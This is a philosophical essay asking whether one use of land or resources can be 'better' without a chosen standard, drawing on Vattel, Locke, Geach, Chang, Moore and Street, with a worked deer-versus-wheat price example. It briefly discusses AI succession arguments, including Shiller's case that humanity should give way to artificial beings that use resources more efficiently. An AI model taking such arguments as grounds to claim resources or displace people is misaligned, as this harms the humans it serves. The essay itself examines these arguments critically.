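# Whether "better use" of land or resources means anything apart from a chosen standard

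## What is being asked when one use of land is called better

People who want land or other resources that somebody else holds have often argued that they would put them to better use. European jurists made this argument about North America, and planning authorities make it when they rezone farmland. Some advocates of AI succession, in which AI systems replace humanity as the main users of the world's resources, make it too. In practice, such a claim comes with a standard for comparing uses, such as revenue, food, welfare or the continuity of a culture. A measure is a standard that yields numbers. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about whether any standard has authority over people who do not already accept it.

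In a hypothetical river valley, the inhabitants hunt along the river and bury their dead on the slopes. Farmers want to plough the valley for wheat, a city downstream wants to flood it for a reservoir, and a technology company wants to cover the flat ground with computing hardware. Wheat is the best use if the standard is food grown in the valley. The reservoir is best if the standard is a secure water supply for the city, and the hardware is probably best if it is revenue. The existing use is best for continuing the inhabitants' way of life, and very likely for wildlife too. The worst use also depends on the standard. The existing use probably ranks last on revenue, while the reservoir may rank last on cultural continuity because it would put the graves under water.

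Naming a standard does not settle what counts towards it. "Food" might mean next year's harvest or the harvests of the next two centuries, and on thin soil the better use could depend on which is meant. It might also include crops that the reservoir's water would irrigate somewhere else. Two people who both care about food can argue about the valley for some time before they find out whether they disagree about anything other than what to count.

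A dispute in Mason County, Kentucky, is similar. Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*, reports that an unnamed AI company offered Ida Huddleston about $60,000 an acre for 71 acres of farmland, and her daughter Delsia Bare $48,000 an acre for another 463. Farmland in the county sells for roughly $6,000 an acre, so by price the data centre is the better use by a factor of eight to ten. Both women refused. "You can't get food out of a data center," Huddleston said, and Bare said she had never wanted to leave her land. County officials pointed to hundreds of permanent jobs and well over a thousand in construction, and the planning commission approved rezoning more than 2,000 acres that the company had assembled from other owners.

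Part of this disagreement is factual. Huddleston and Bare doubt that the jobs will appear, and if local employment is the standard, the number of jobs created will eventually show who was right. The remark about food is different, because the officials could fully agree with it and still want the data centre.

The blogger Andy Masley takes the opposite side in the same kind of dispute, calling data centres "the most optimized use of land physically possible". Part of his case is tax revenue per unit of area. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres take up 3% of the land and bring in 38% of the county's general fund revenue. This makes them optimal for raising county revenue, but "optimized" has no meaning without a stated goal. Masley also argues that the United States has far more farmland than it needs, so losing one field hardly matters. This is a better answer to Huddleston, because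 here Masley accepts food as a standard and questions how much another acre of it is worth when there is already plenty.

### Ranking the uses and taking the land

Arguments of this kind tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether one use of land can be better than another without reference to a standard. The second is whether, if a standard is needed, a particular one is correct, so that anyone who ranks the valley's uses by a different one is mistaken. The third is whether being the better user gives anyone a right to take the land.

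The last of these is easy to separate from the others. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller 2017) argues that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, humanity should arrange its own extinction, because the "effort, land, energy, raw materials" that keep humans alive could do more good in sustaining those creatures. The standard is how much well-being a given stock of resources can support. Yet Shiller says outright that the argument does not justify forcing the change on people who object to it, so the creatures would be the better users of these resources without having a right to seize them. The extinction would come in relative comfort, through generational replacement or a gradual decline in numbers, and people who wanted children of their own could still have them.

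By contrast, the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel held in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758) that the earth belongs to mankind in general and exists to feed it. He argued that if every nation lived by hunting, fishing and wild fruits, the earth could not support a tenth of the people then living. He concluded that nations have a duty to cultivate their land. Those that live by hunting or herding, he wrote, hold more land than they would need if they worked it, and have "no reason to complain" if more industrious and more crowded peoples occupy part of it. On this ground he judged the Europeans "lawfully entitled" to settle land of which the Indigenous peoples of North America made "no actual and constant use".

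That argument depends mainly on its premise about what the earth is for. Without it, a farmer who could grow more food in the valley has no claim to the land on that ground. Vattel also used more than one standard. Within a nation, he held that the government should see that the soil yields "the greatest and most advantageous revenue possible", but between nations he judged land use by how many people the land can feed. A valley planted with tobacco might bring in a lot of revenue while feeding nobody.

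In Vattel's account of trade, the owner of goods alone judges whether he needs them himself, and a would-be buyer must accept that judgment even if it is bad. Oddly, Vattel gives hunters no such privilege over their land. He would reply that they never properly possessed it, because wandering over a territory is not "a true and legal possession". But that test of possession already depends on the cultivator's idea of use, so there is good reason to settle what a standard is and who has to accept it before turning to anybody's rights. The right to take land comes up below only where a writer, as Vattel did, derives it from a ranking of uses.

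### What "independent of any standard" could mean

Suppose the farmers say that wheat is the better use of the valley, regardless of what anyone thinks. They could be making any of three claims, some of which require much more to be true than others.

The boldest claim is that wheat is simply better, without reference to any standard. "Better" would then have to relate the two uses directly, so that the question "better in what respect?" had no answer and needed none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* calls something close to this "goodness simpliciter", the plain goodness to which traditional utilitarians appeal. It differs from being good for someone and from being good as a thing of some kind, as a good knife is. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, holds that a comparison is complete only if it specifies a respect in which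 the items compare. For example, a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't be simply greater.

A more modest claim is that the ranking is judge-independent. The farmers now admit to using a standard, but hold that it is correct whoever applies it, whatever their culture, interests or kind of mind. If they are right, a hunter, an accountant and a machine that all knew the relevant facts would each be wrong to rank the valley's uses by any other standard. The best use could still vary with circumstances. If welfare is the correct standard, the reservoir might be best in a dry century and the wheat in a wet one. General agreement would not establish the claim, because everyone on earth might rank land by revenue and that could still be only a shared taste.

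The farmers could also mean that their ranking comes out the same on every reasonable standard, which can be true even if no standard is the correct one. A plan to fill the valley with waste that poisoned the river would do worse than wheat on food, water, welfare and cultural continuity, and probably on revenue too once somebody had to pay for the clean-up. People with different standards could therefore agree to reject it.

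It is hard to settle which standards count as "reasonable". If the farmers admit every standard anybody could hold, nothing is robust, since someone can always be found who prizes poisoned rivers. If they admit only one, robustness is just judge-independence. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed an account of "better" that helps here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that, on this account, X is better than Y if and only if reason requires everyone to prefer X to Y, so X must rank above Y in every ordering a rational person may hold. Where reason permits a preference either way, neither is better. Applied to the valley, this might well put the waste dump at the bottom and leave the other four uses unranked against each other. That is a real result, but it doesn't help the farmers against the hunters.

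### Order, distance and the diagonal of a square

An ordinal ranking puts things in order, and a cardinal ranking also gives the distances between them in units. If the city's engineers know only that the reservoir would store more water than the valley does now, they have an ordinal ranking. They would need to know how many litres more to have a cardinal one.

When there is only one standard, ranking the uses is often enough. Comparing them is harder when standards conflict. Wheat is better for food and the burial ground is better for continuity, so a planner who wants to weigh the gain against the loss has to know the size of each in the same unit. Cost-benefit analysis converts both into money. As Chang points out, it presupposes that the value of the options has a cardinal measure, and where there is none it can be a crude rule of thumb at best.

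The word "incommensurable", for things that lack such a measure, comes from Greek geometry. Two lengths have a common measure if some third length fits a whole number of times into both, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Commensurable and incommensurable magnitudes*. The side and diagonal of a square have no common measure. Suppose some length did fit exactly m times into the side and n times into the diagonal, and take the largest such length, so that m and n have no common factor. Pythagoras' theorem gives n² = 2m², so n² is even. Then n is also even and can be written as 2k. This gives 4k² = 2m², so m² = 2k², and m is even as well. Both m and n are therefore divisible by 2, which contradicts their having no common factor, so no such length exists.

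The diagonal of a square is visibly longer than its side, although the Greeks could not state the difference in whole units or fractions of them. Here, two items are incommensurable when no single scale of units can represent the value of both. They are incomparable when no ranking holds between them with respect to a given standard. Incomparable items are always incommensurable, since a shared scale would rank them, but incommensurable items can still be comparable. Chang's example is a choice between spending a bonus on a new car and giving the money to Oxfam. There may be no unit that captures the value of both, but the gift may still be morally better.

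The geometrical case is a weaker precedent than it looks for the hope that economists or moral philosophers only need to find the right numbers to compare graves with wheat. Mathematicians later admitted irrational numbers, which put the diagonal at √2 times the side on one scale of real numbers, but side and diagonal were already both lengths. The parties to the land dispute disagree about whether a burial ground and a harvest are both amounts of some one thing.

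Writers use "incommensurable" inconsistently. The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recommended reserving the word for the lack of a cardinal scale, which is the sense used here. The later version of the same entry applies it to two items when neither is better and they are not equally good, and some authors treat it as a synonym for "incomparable". Many arguments that nobody can rank ways of life because they are incommensurable depend on switching between these senses.

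There is a serious argument, however, that some items cannot be ranked as better than, worse than or equal to each other. Chang calls it the Small Improvement Argument, and the best-known example is Joseph Raz's choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. In the valley, suppose an adviser considers what would be best for the people of the region and finds that neither the wheat nor the burial ground is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly heavier crop should make the wheat better. Yet it seems absurd that a few extra sacks should settle the matter, so the two are not equal either.

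Some philosophers conclude that the two uses are incomparable in that respect. Others, including John Broome, attribute the appearance to vagueness. "Better", like "bald", has borderline cases, and this may be one. Alternatively, one use may be better and the adviser knows too little to tell. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang rejects the assumption that every ranking must be "better", "worse" or "equally good", and proposes that items can be comparable in a fourth way, by being on a par. Which of these explanations is right makes little difference to the farmers, unless wheat is in fact better and the adviser doesn't know it.

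A graveyard and a wheat field can still be compared in some respects. The wheat field produces more calories, for example. The claim worth arguing about is that they can't be ranked with respect to whatever ought to decide what happens to the valley.

### The main positions

One long tradition measures land use by price or output, as John Locke did when he compared a cultivated acre with an unworked one. Others prefer welfare, which can count the hunters' grief as well as the farmers' food. A welfare standard may also favour newcomers with a great capacity for welfare, such as the digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources" that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers. A third group rejects both measures and holds that each way of life supplies its own standard, so the hunters already use their valley well and an outsider's ranking of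 it has no special authority. A more cautious group doubts that anyone will find the one correct standard and looks for rankings that hold under a range of standards.

The sides in the dispute about AI succession don't match these positions. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the label but quotes a definition by Sigal Samuel of Vox, who says successionists believe that AIs could become humanity's moral superiors. Successionists might mean that AIs would meet standards people already hold better than humans do. If they mean that AIs would be right to apply a different standard that humans ought to accept even if they never do, their claim requires that standard to be judge-independent.

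## Whether anything can be better without a standard

The boldest claim the farmers could have been making is that wheat is simply better, without reference to any standard. The philosophers Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that such a claim is meaningless rather than false. They were both attacking G. E. Moore, who based his theory of ethics on the assumption that such claims make sense.

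### "Good" and "a big flea"

Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, distinguished predicative adjectives from attributive ones. "Red" is predicative, because a red book is just something that is a book and is red. "Big" is attributive. If "a big flea" meant a flea that is also big, then a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. It isn't, so "big" has no definite sense until a noun supplies the scale.

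Geach then applied the same test to "good". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining the information that it is good with the information that it is a car. Geach concluded that "good" is always attributive and that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad"; a thing can only be a good or bad so-and-so. When the noun is missing, as in "Seggie is good", the listener has to supply one, and so has to know whether Seggie is a man, a village or a dog.

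Geach thinks some nouns, such as "thing" and "event", are too empty to supply a standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event.

In the valley, then, the farmers can call the flat ground better farmland than the slopes, and the hunters can call the slopes a better burial ground. "Farmland" and "burial ground" each give a fairly definite idea of what the land is for. But the dispute is over the better use of the land, and "use" seems closer to "event" than to "farmland". We can know that something is a use of land without knowing what would make it a good one, so if Geach is right, "the wheat is better" is an incomplete claim.

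### Good in some way, for some end

Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, reached much the same conclusion from moral theory. She argued against consequentialism, the idea that people ought to do whatever will make the world better than anything else they could do. Applying it requires knowing which events are good, but when a football team wins a final, one fan says "That's good" and another says "That's bad". One could try to decide who is right by adding up how good the result is for everyone affected. But that would mean I ought to inflict a small loss on you whenever I would gain more than you would lose, and Thomson thinks that can't be right.

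Thomson thinks the question has no answer because it isn't a real question. When people call something good, they mean that it is good in some way, such as being a good fountain pen, being good for England, being good at chess, or tasting good. St Francis and chocolate are both good. If they shared a single property of goodness, it would make sense to ask which had more of it, and she thinks it plainly doesn't. On this view, the wheat can be good for the farmers and bad for the hunters, with no further fact about whether it is good.

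Ruth Chang's requirement that a comparison specify a respect is more permissive. Her *Introduction* to a collection of essays on incommensurability treats "better" as a three-place relation, in which x is better than y with respect to V. She calls V the covering value, and it can be anything that makes a meaningful evaluative comparison possible, from moral goodness to efficiency to pleasing one's grandmother. She argues for this mainly by inviting the reader to try comparing things without one. Suppose someone says only that philosophy is better than pushpin, an old children's game. Philosophy may be better for gaining a certain kind of understanding, and pushpin may be better for relaxing or for training hand and eye. A listener who has no idea which respect the speaker means doesn't know what the claim is.

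Chang's claim is easier to accept than Geach's because the value V can be as general as moral goodness, but for the same reason it rules out less. Somebody who says that the wheat is morally better has named a value, as Chang requires, even if the hunters find this no more persuasive than simply calling it better.

The philosopher Stephen Finlay's end-relational account is more specific about what fills the gap. It holds that "good" always refers to an end, so a thing is good in relation to some goal. Coffey (2014), in *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness*, credits Finlay with first working the idea out and defends a rival version. An obvious difficulty for end-relational accounts is that "coffee is good" seems to be about coffee and nothing else. Coffey points out that "is in front of me" also needs only one noun to make a sentence, although it plainly expresses a relation,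 so the grammar of "coffee is good" doesn't rule out a relation to an end.

Coffey's positive argument starts from humdrum cases such as parking spaces and routes to work. These are good because of how they bear on somebody's goals. "Good" has the same meaning when people talk about morality as when they talk about parking. So moral goodness is a relation to goals too. The price is that nothing is good for its own sake, and Coffey has to argue that practical reasoning can manage without the idea. (Finlay, as Coffey reads him, lets a state of affairs be good relative to itself, which might soften the blow.)

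The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared meaning to a shared relation to ends. Something else could unite the uses of "good", as Coffey recognises, and Cosker-Rowland (2015) proposes a candidate in *In defence of good simpliciter*. On this account, whenever something is good in any of these senses, somebody has reason to respond to it positively, for example by wanting it or protecting it. If a knife is good, anybody who needs a knife has such a reason. If something is good for a particular person, those who care about her have one. If something were plain good, everyone would have one. This would explain why we use one word in all these cases, without making every kind of goodness a relation to a goal.

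### Where the grammar gives out

Geach's examples show that "good" is often attributive, but he needs it to be always attributive. That step is risky because some adjectives can be used both ways. A man can be a famous stamp collector without being famous, because only other collectors have heard of him, yet Muhammad Ali was simply famous. "Good" may also have both uses.

Thomson took up this example in a later book. She allowed that people can be simply famous, because everyone knows that this amounts to being well known, but she thought nobody can say what being simply good amounts to. Tucker objects in *Simply Good* that this reverses the argument. The grammar of "good" was supposed to be evidence that there is no such property, but Thomson now relies on the lack of the property to justify that reading of the grammar.

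In some sentences, "bad" also seems to need no noun. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, gives the example of a nuclear missile, which many people think evil without thinking it a bad missile, and which may be an excellent one. Geach could look for an implied noun, but "weapon" won't do, since the missile is an excellent weapon too. "Artefact" sets either no standard or a standard of efficiency, by which the missile is good. "Peace-keeping device" is more promising, but a failure to keep the peace would be a reason for calling the missile bad, and somebody who calls it bad means more than that it has failed.

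Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, accept that the original argument fails and try to rebuild it. They argue that if there is a property of plain goodness, people can think about it, and if they can think about it, they can express it by using "good" on its own, as in "pleasure is good". If "good" can express the property there, it can also express it in front of a noun. But it can't. For example, "a famous vegetarian" usually means a famous person who happens not to eat meat, but "a good vegetarian" never means a vegetarian who is also plain good. They conclude that the property doesn't exist.

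The step about nouns is doubtful. Some English adjectives work after a verb but not before a noun. A child can be asleep, for example, but nobody speaks of an asleep child. The step therefore needs support from something peculiar to "good". Pigden had also already given another explanation for the missing phrase. Listeners who hear "good" next to a noun take the noun to set the standard, so a speaker who used the phrase to ascribe plain goodness would mislead them. If that is why people avoid the phrase, its absence doesn't show that plain goodness doesn't exist. The linguistic arguments show that the farmers need to explain what they mean, but not that no explanation is possible.

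### The world with the wheat

Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the best-known explanation of how something could be better without a chosen standard. Moore thought that one kind of goodness is fundamental to ethics and can't be defined, and that whether a thing has it depends only on the thing's own nature. On his view, the right act is whichever one makes the world as good as it can be.

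Thomson took Moore to mean a property shared by everything that is good in any way. Tucker, who describes himself as a Moorean, agrees with her that this would be hopeless. If something were not good in any way, it would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way, and so it would be good in some way after all. Everything therefore has this property. By parallel reasoning, everything is also bad in some way, so the property could never be used to rank one thing above another.

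But Moore wrote that his "good" was only one of the things the word commonly stands for. Tucker takes him to have meant intrinsic goodness, which a good prison need not have. Moore offered a test to help people grasp the idea: something with intrinsic goodness would keep it even if nothing else existed. This reading solves the puzzle about St Francis and chocolate, because chocolate's good taste is no reason to place it on the same scale as a saint.

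A field of wheat would probably fail this test, since its value lies in what it does for people, and a field that existed alone would have nobody to feed. The graves are harder to judge, and some would insist that a river full of otters would be good even with no one there to see it. A Moorean therefore wants to compare everything that would exist under each plan. "The wheat is better" becomes short for "the world in which the valley grows wheat is better than the world in which it stays as it is". The comparison includes the farmers' meals, the hunters' grief, the otters, and however the city ends up getting its water.

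If Moore is right, one world can be better than another without reference to a standard. Geach would object that "world", like "event", is too empty a noun to supply a standard, and Almotahari and Hosein doubt that phrases such as "good possible world" can rescue consequentialism. Tucker concedes part of this, because being a state of affairs doesn't set a standard of goodness the way being an umbrella does. But he argues that Moore's goodness is a primitive, a concept that a theory leaves undefined and uses to explain others, and that it isn't relative to a kind of thing, a person or a purpose. Every theory has primitives, and the fair way to judge one is by how much it helps the theory explain. Moore's may help a lot in moral philosophy. It helps less in a dispute over a valley, because people who agree about every fact in two worlds can still disagree about which is better, and the primitive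 gives them no way to settle it.

Cosker-Rowland defends plain goodness by pointing out that many existing arguments depend on it. Some people think democracy is valuable over and above the benefits it brings to anybody. Retributivists think it good that serious wrongdoers suffer punishment, even where no one gains. If talk of plain goodness is meaningless, so are these claims, and it would take a strong argument to show that. Ordinary speakers make similar claims, for instance that it is good that the United Kingdom pardoned Alan Turing, the mathematician whom a British court had convicted for homosexual acts. The pardon came decades after Turing's death, so it can't have benefited him much.

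Thomson also complains that nobody knows how to find out whether something is plain good. Cosker-Rowland replies that the same complaint would apply to good people and good films, which Thomson regarded as ordinary cases of being good in a way, since people disagree just as deeply about what makes a person or a film good. This reply seems right, but it answers only the objections that are specific to plain goodness. Cosker-Rowland expressly leaves aside relativists and those who hold that no moral judgement is true, so the farmers would still have to deal with both.

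Another sceptic, Richard Kraut, grants that the idea of plain goodness is intelligible but denies that anything has this property. He argues partly that plain goodness would lead to double counting. If smoking will cause me pain, the pain is bad for me, and it seems absurd to add that it is also simply bad, as though this were another reason to quit. Cosker-Rowland answers that neither kind of badness is a reason in its own right. The pain is the reason, and to call it bad in either sense is only to refer back to it. Derek Parfit similarly argues that if a medicine is the safest, the most effective and the best, a patient doesn't have three reasons to take it.

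This answer preserves plain goodness but makes it less useful for winning arguments. Once the farmers have said that the wheat would feed ten thousand people, adding "and it is simply better" gives the hunters nothing more to weigh. The hunters dispute whether feeding ten thousand people matters more than keeping the graves, and the farmers will have to argue directly that it does.

### Whether plain goodness is itself a standard

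A Moorean compares worlds by their intrinsic goodness, so intrinsic goodness is itself a standard. Chang similarly holds that someone who calls a thing "simply better" has some value in mind, possibly a privileged one. A Moorean might object that "better with respect to goodness" is as redundant as "longer with respect to length". That may be so, but "longer" still compares length rather than weight, and "better" here still compares a particular kind of goodness. Moore himself carefully distinguished that kind from others.

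Pigden's evidence supports the same conclusion, perhaps more than he intends. He cites *1066 and All That* (1930), a comic history of England in which W. C. Sellar and R. J. Yeatman make fun of textbooks that label kings and acts of Parliament "Good Things". Nobody asks "a good what?", which supports his point about grammar. But Pigden says that a Good Thing has to promote liberty and democracy, and also Britain's position as Top Nation, which is a parochial standard. A planning officer who calls growth a good thing may be relying on an equally parochial standard.

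Pigden defines a good thing as one that meets certain requirements, which are usually somebody's. A counter-revolution, for example, can be good from the financiers' point of view. Goodness in Moore's sense is peculiar because its requirements belong to nobody, and a whole society can be wrong about them. Pigden finds this idea intelligible but thinks no such requirements exist, so moral claims that depend on them are mostly false. The farmers' claim about the wheat could therefore make sense without anyone's standard and still be false.

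So plain goodness looks much more like a standard said to be correct for everyone than a way of doing without standards. A believer in it can agree that every ranking needs a standard, and add that there is one standard nobody is entitled to reject.

Even that addition is optional. Cosker-Rowland distinguishes what makes a thing good, such as the pleasure it gives, from what makes pleasure count. A believer in plain goodness could say that pleasure counts only because people would judge it good under ideal conditions. The wheat might then be plain better, not merely better for the farmers, even though this depended on facts about human judgement. An individual or a culture could be wrong by such a standard, but it isn't obvious that the standard would bind a nonhuman mind.

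### From needing a standard to relativism

Even if every ranking needs a standard, it doesn't follow that every ranking is relative to whoever does the ranking, though people often infer this. Chang describes a judge at a piano competition who gives first prize to Anastice instead of Beatrice. If the judge explains that Anastice has the better reputation, or looked more attractive, Beatrice has every right to be furious. One can rank pianists by reputation or looks, but musical talent is what matters in this choice, whatever the judge prefers.

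Geach was not a relativist. He compared "good" to "the square of". No single multiplier gives the square of every number, but the square of seven is forty-nine whoever calculates it. Similarly, what makes a knife good differs from what makes a stomach good, but neither depends on anyone's tastes. On Geach's account, one can also call a man a good burglar without approving of him.

The valley has no equivalent of the competition rules. Nobody decided in advance whether its uses would be judged on food or on continuity, and the parties would not have agreed on the choice. Geach does suggest a standard that nobody can opt out of. People care about good knives only if they want a knife, but everyone has to choose how to act, so whether something is a good human act matters to everyone. Ploughing a valley is a human act, so the standard would apply to it. But he admits that it is much harder to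 get from "human act" to "good human act" than from "knife" to "good knife", and he doesn't spell out what the standard requires. It would also be a standard for human beings, and creatures with a different nature might have another.

Relativists also have trouble explaining disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* recounts one of Moore's arguments against the view that moral judgements report the speaker's approval. If I report that I approve of something and you report that you disapprove of it, both reports can be true, and we haven't disagreed. Likewise, if the farmers mean only "better by our standard" and the hunters mean only "worse by ours", both can be right, yet they seem to disagree. One possible answer is that they are expressing conflicting attitudes, much as the philosopher C. L. Stevenson proposed. The conflict over the valley may well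 be of this sort, since only one of the plans can go ahead, and people can clash over what to do without contradicting each other about any fact.

Even if one standard is privileged, it would have to take account of the others. Food, water, revenue and the graves all seem to matter, and something has to determine how much each counts. Chang has argued in later work that a more comprehensive value does this, one that has the conflicting values as its parts and often has no name. In her clearest example, a philosophy department must choose between Aye, who is original but hopeless at history, and Bea, who is unoriginal but a bit better at history. Aye is the right choice, and Chang holds that this is because the more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, includes both qualities and gives more weight to originality.

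The philosopher James Okapal isn't convinced that such values exist. He accepts that the lack of a name doesn't disprove them, but it is hardly evidence for them. "Philosophical talent" might be just a label for a list of qualities, giving no way to weigh them. Principles could also decide the choice instead. A department might follow the rule that historical sensitivity stops mattering once originality is a consideration, and it would then choose Aye without appealing to any larger value.

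Okapal also attacks Chang's analogy between a comprehensive value and the picture that shows where the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle go. On one reading, the picture leaves no room for disagreement about the finished puzzle, but Chang insists that people who agree about what matters in a choice can still disagree about how much weight to give each consideration.

These objections somewhat weaken the hope of finding a single value that would rank everything in the valley, but they don't affect the claim that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. Replacing values with principles doesn't end the argument either. A rule against flooding burial grounds would block the reservoir without anyone having to weigh graves against water, but the city would then ask why anyone should adopt that rule.

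### Evolution and the knowledge of value

A standard that was correct for everyone would be of little use if nobody could identify it. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that realists, who believe that truths about value hold independently of anybody's attitudes, cannot explain how anyone would know such a standard.

The argument starts from natural selection, which has greatly influenced what human beings value. People who looked after their children and returned favours tended to leave more descendants, who inherited the same inclinations. Realists have to explain how this process is related to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, human values could be anywhere near the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course.

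The alternative is that evolution favoured ancestors who could detect truths about value. Street thinks this is a scientific hypothesis and a poor one. Parents who care for their children have more surviving children whether or not such care is objectively good, so the objective truth adds nothing to the explanation. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. In the valley, history could then explain both the farmers' respect for a full granary and the hunters' attachment to their dead, whatever the truth about value. Neither side could treat the strength of its feeling as a sign that it had found the correct standard.

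The main realist reply is that human values could match the truth without having been selected for doing so. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain value claim is true, and the other side if it is false. For example, animals evolved to hate pain because it goes with injury. If pain is bad, evolution led people to a true belief, even though its truth had nothing to do with why they hold it. If pain is not bad, evolution has misled people, and a realist can say so. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already had about moral knowledge.

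Others object to different parts of the argument. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. A seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out another common response, that Street's argument would also count against realism about reasons for belief, and hardly anyone wants to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

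The reply from pain seems circular, since it assumes a value judgement in order to defend value judgements. Realists can fairly answer that people also have to use their eyes to check their eyesight. But the reply is only as strong as the judgement it starts from. Almost everyone accepts that pain is bad, though a mind with a different history, such as an artificial one, might not. The farmers and the hunters, however, disagree about how much a harvest is worth compared with a burial ground, so neither side can assume its own answer in order to show that evolution led it to the truth.

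## Price and output as the common measure

The farmers and the hunters can trade without agreeing about what matters. A hunter who thinks ploughing is a miserable way to live can still sell hides to a farmer who thinks hunting is idleness, and both may be pleased with the bargain. They only have to agree on a price. People who rank uses of land by price can claim just that people with different purposes can share this measure, without claiming to know what the earth is for.

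Prices also carry information that no planner has. If a drought leaves the city short of water, households will pay more for it, and the city's engineers can then offer more for the valley. The farmers may know nothing about the drought, but the money they would give up by refusing gives them a reason to take the city's need for water into account. A ranking by price therefore counts the wants of many people who take no part in discussions about the valley.

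Productive use can also benefit people other than the user. *Armstrong on justice, well-being and natural resources* (David Miller, 2021) gives the example of Portland stone, a limestone quarried for centuries on the Isle of Portland in Dorset. Builders used it for the new St Paul's Cathedral after the Great Fire of London, and much of central London is made of it, including the British Museum and Buckingham Palace. The quarrymen did not consume the stone and probably got little enjoyment from it, but millions of Londoners and tourists enjoy it every day. Counting only what the islanders gained from their quarries would leave out most of the benefit.

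### Locke's two acres

John Locke made the best-known comparison of this kind in the *Second Treatise* (1689). He assumes that God gave the earth to humankind in common, for "the Support and Comfort of their being". Before people wanted more than they needed, he writes, the intrinsic value of things depended only on their usefulness to human life. So he measures an acre's yield in provisions, or in what he calls the conveniences of life, such as food, clothing and shelter.

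Locke first estimates that an acre of enclosed and cultivated land yields ten times the provisions of an equally rich acre lying in common. Someone who gets from ten acres what would otherwise take a hundred has, he argues, in effect given ninety acres to mankind. He then says that this ratio is very low and that the real one is much nearer a hundred to one. He doubts that a thousand acres of uncultivated America yield their inhabitants as many conveniences as ten acres of well-farmed Devonshire. He adds that a king with a large and fruitful territory in America eats, lodges and dresses worse than a day labourer in England.

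Up to this point Locke uses a single, sensible measure. Farming usually gets more food out of an acre than hunting does, and the hunters could check this for themselves.

Locke then compares two acres. One is in England and bears twenty bushels of wheat. The other is in America and would bear as much with the same husbandry, so he says they have "the same natural, intrinsick Value", which already treats the American acre as potential wheat land. Yet he values the benefit mankind gets from the English acre in a year at five pounds, and from the American one at possibly less than a penny, if "all the Profit an Indian received from it" were "valued, and sold here".

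When Locke writes "sold here," he changes the measure from what land does for the people who live on it to what an English buyer would pay. The Indian's profit from the acre might include a share of a deer, some useful plants and a familiar place to camp. Hardly any of this would sell in England, and the camping place would fetch nothing.

The gap between the English and American acres also widens when Locke measures it in money. Five pounds against a penny is 1,200 to one, at 240 pence to the pound, and Locke commits himself to at least a thousand to one. His highest ratio when counting conveniences was about a hundred to one. Between the two estimates he reports nothing new about how the Americans live, so most of the extra factor of ten seems to come from pricing the hunter's gains in a market where nobody wants them.

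The test could just as well run the other way, with the English farmer's profit valued and sold in an American village that has no use for coins. The farmer would do badly because, as Locke explains later in the same chapter, *Of Property*, gold and silver have their value only from people's consent, while the things most useful to life are perishable goods like those the Americans look for. Locke asks what a hundred thousand acres of excellent land, already cultivated and stocked with cattle, would be worth to a man in the middle of America with no hope of trading with the rest of the world. He answers that it would not be worth enclosing more than the man's family could use. By Locke's own account, then, land can have a low price just because it is far from a market.

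Both comparisons also measure output per acre, which is odd for a writer who thinks that labour accounts for nine tenths of the value of useful products, and more likely ninety-nine hundredths. He lists the work of the ploughman, the thresher and the baker, and of those who dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough. Five pounds for twenty bushels is five shillings a bushel, which looks like the price of the crop before anybody has paid these workers. Where land is plentiful, people might reasonably care more about food per day of work than food per acre, and it isn't obvious that the English labourer would produce more by that measure.

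None of this refutes the claim about provisions. If the standard is how many people an acre can feed, farming is the better use, as Vattel also argued. But Locke also calls land left wholly to nature "waste", which implies that whatever the hunters get from it doesn't count. Horace Albright, a US national parks official, remembered a similar remark by William Mulholland, the engineer who brought Los Angeles its water. Mulholland said he would photograph the Yosemite Valley, send the pictures to every library in the country, and then dam the valley to stop the waste.

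### Deer, bushels and whose prices

The ranking can change when prices change, even if output stays the same. Suppose the valley has two possible uses. Use H, mostly hunting, yields 40 deer and 10 bushels of wheat a year. Use W, mostly farming, yields 5 deer and 200 bushels. A deer trades for ten bushels among the hunters and for one among the farmers.

| | Deer | Bushels | Total at hunters' prices (deer 10, bushel 1) | Total at farmers' prices (deer 1, bushel 1) |
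|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use H | 40 | 10 | 410 | 50 |
| Use W | 5 | 200 | 250 | 205 |

At the hunters' prices, hunting is the better use of the valley by 410 to 250, and at the farmers' prices, wheat is better by 205 to 50. Both sides calculate correctly and agree on how many animals and bushels each use yields, so their results differ only because their prices do. If a deer is worth p bushels, the totals are equal when 40p + 10 = 5p + 200, which makes p about 5.4. Hunting is the better use above that price, and wheat is better below it.

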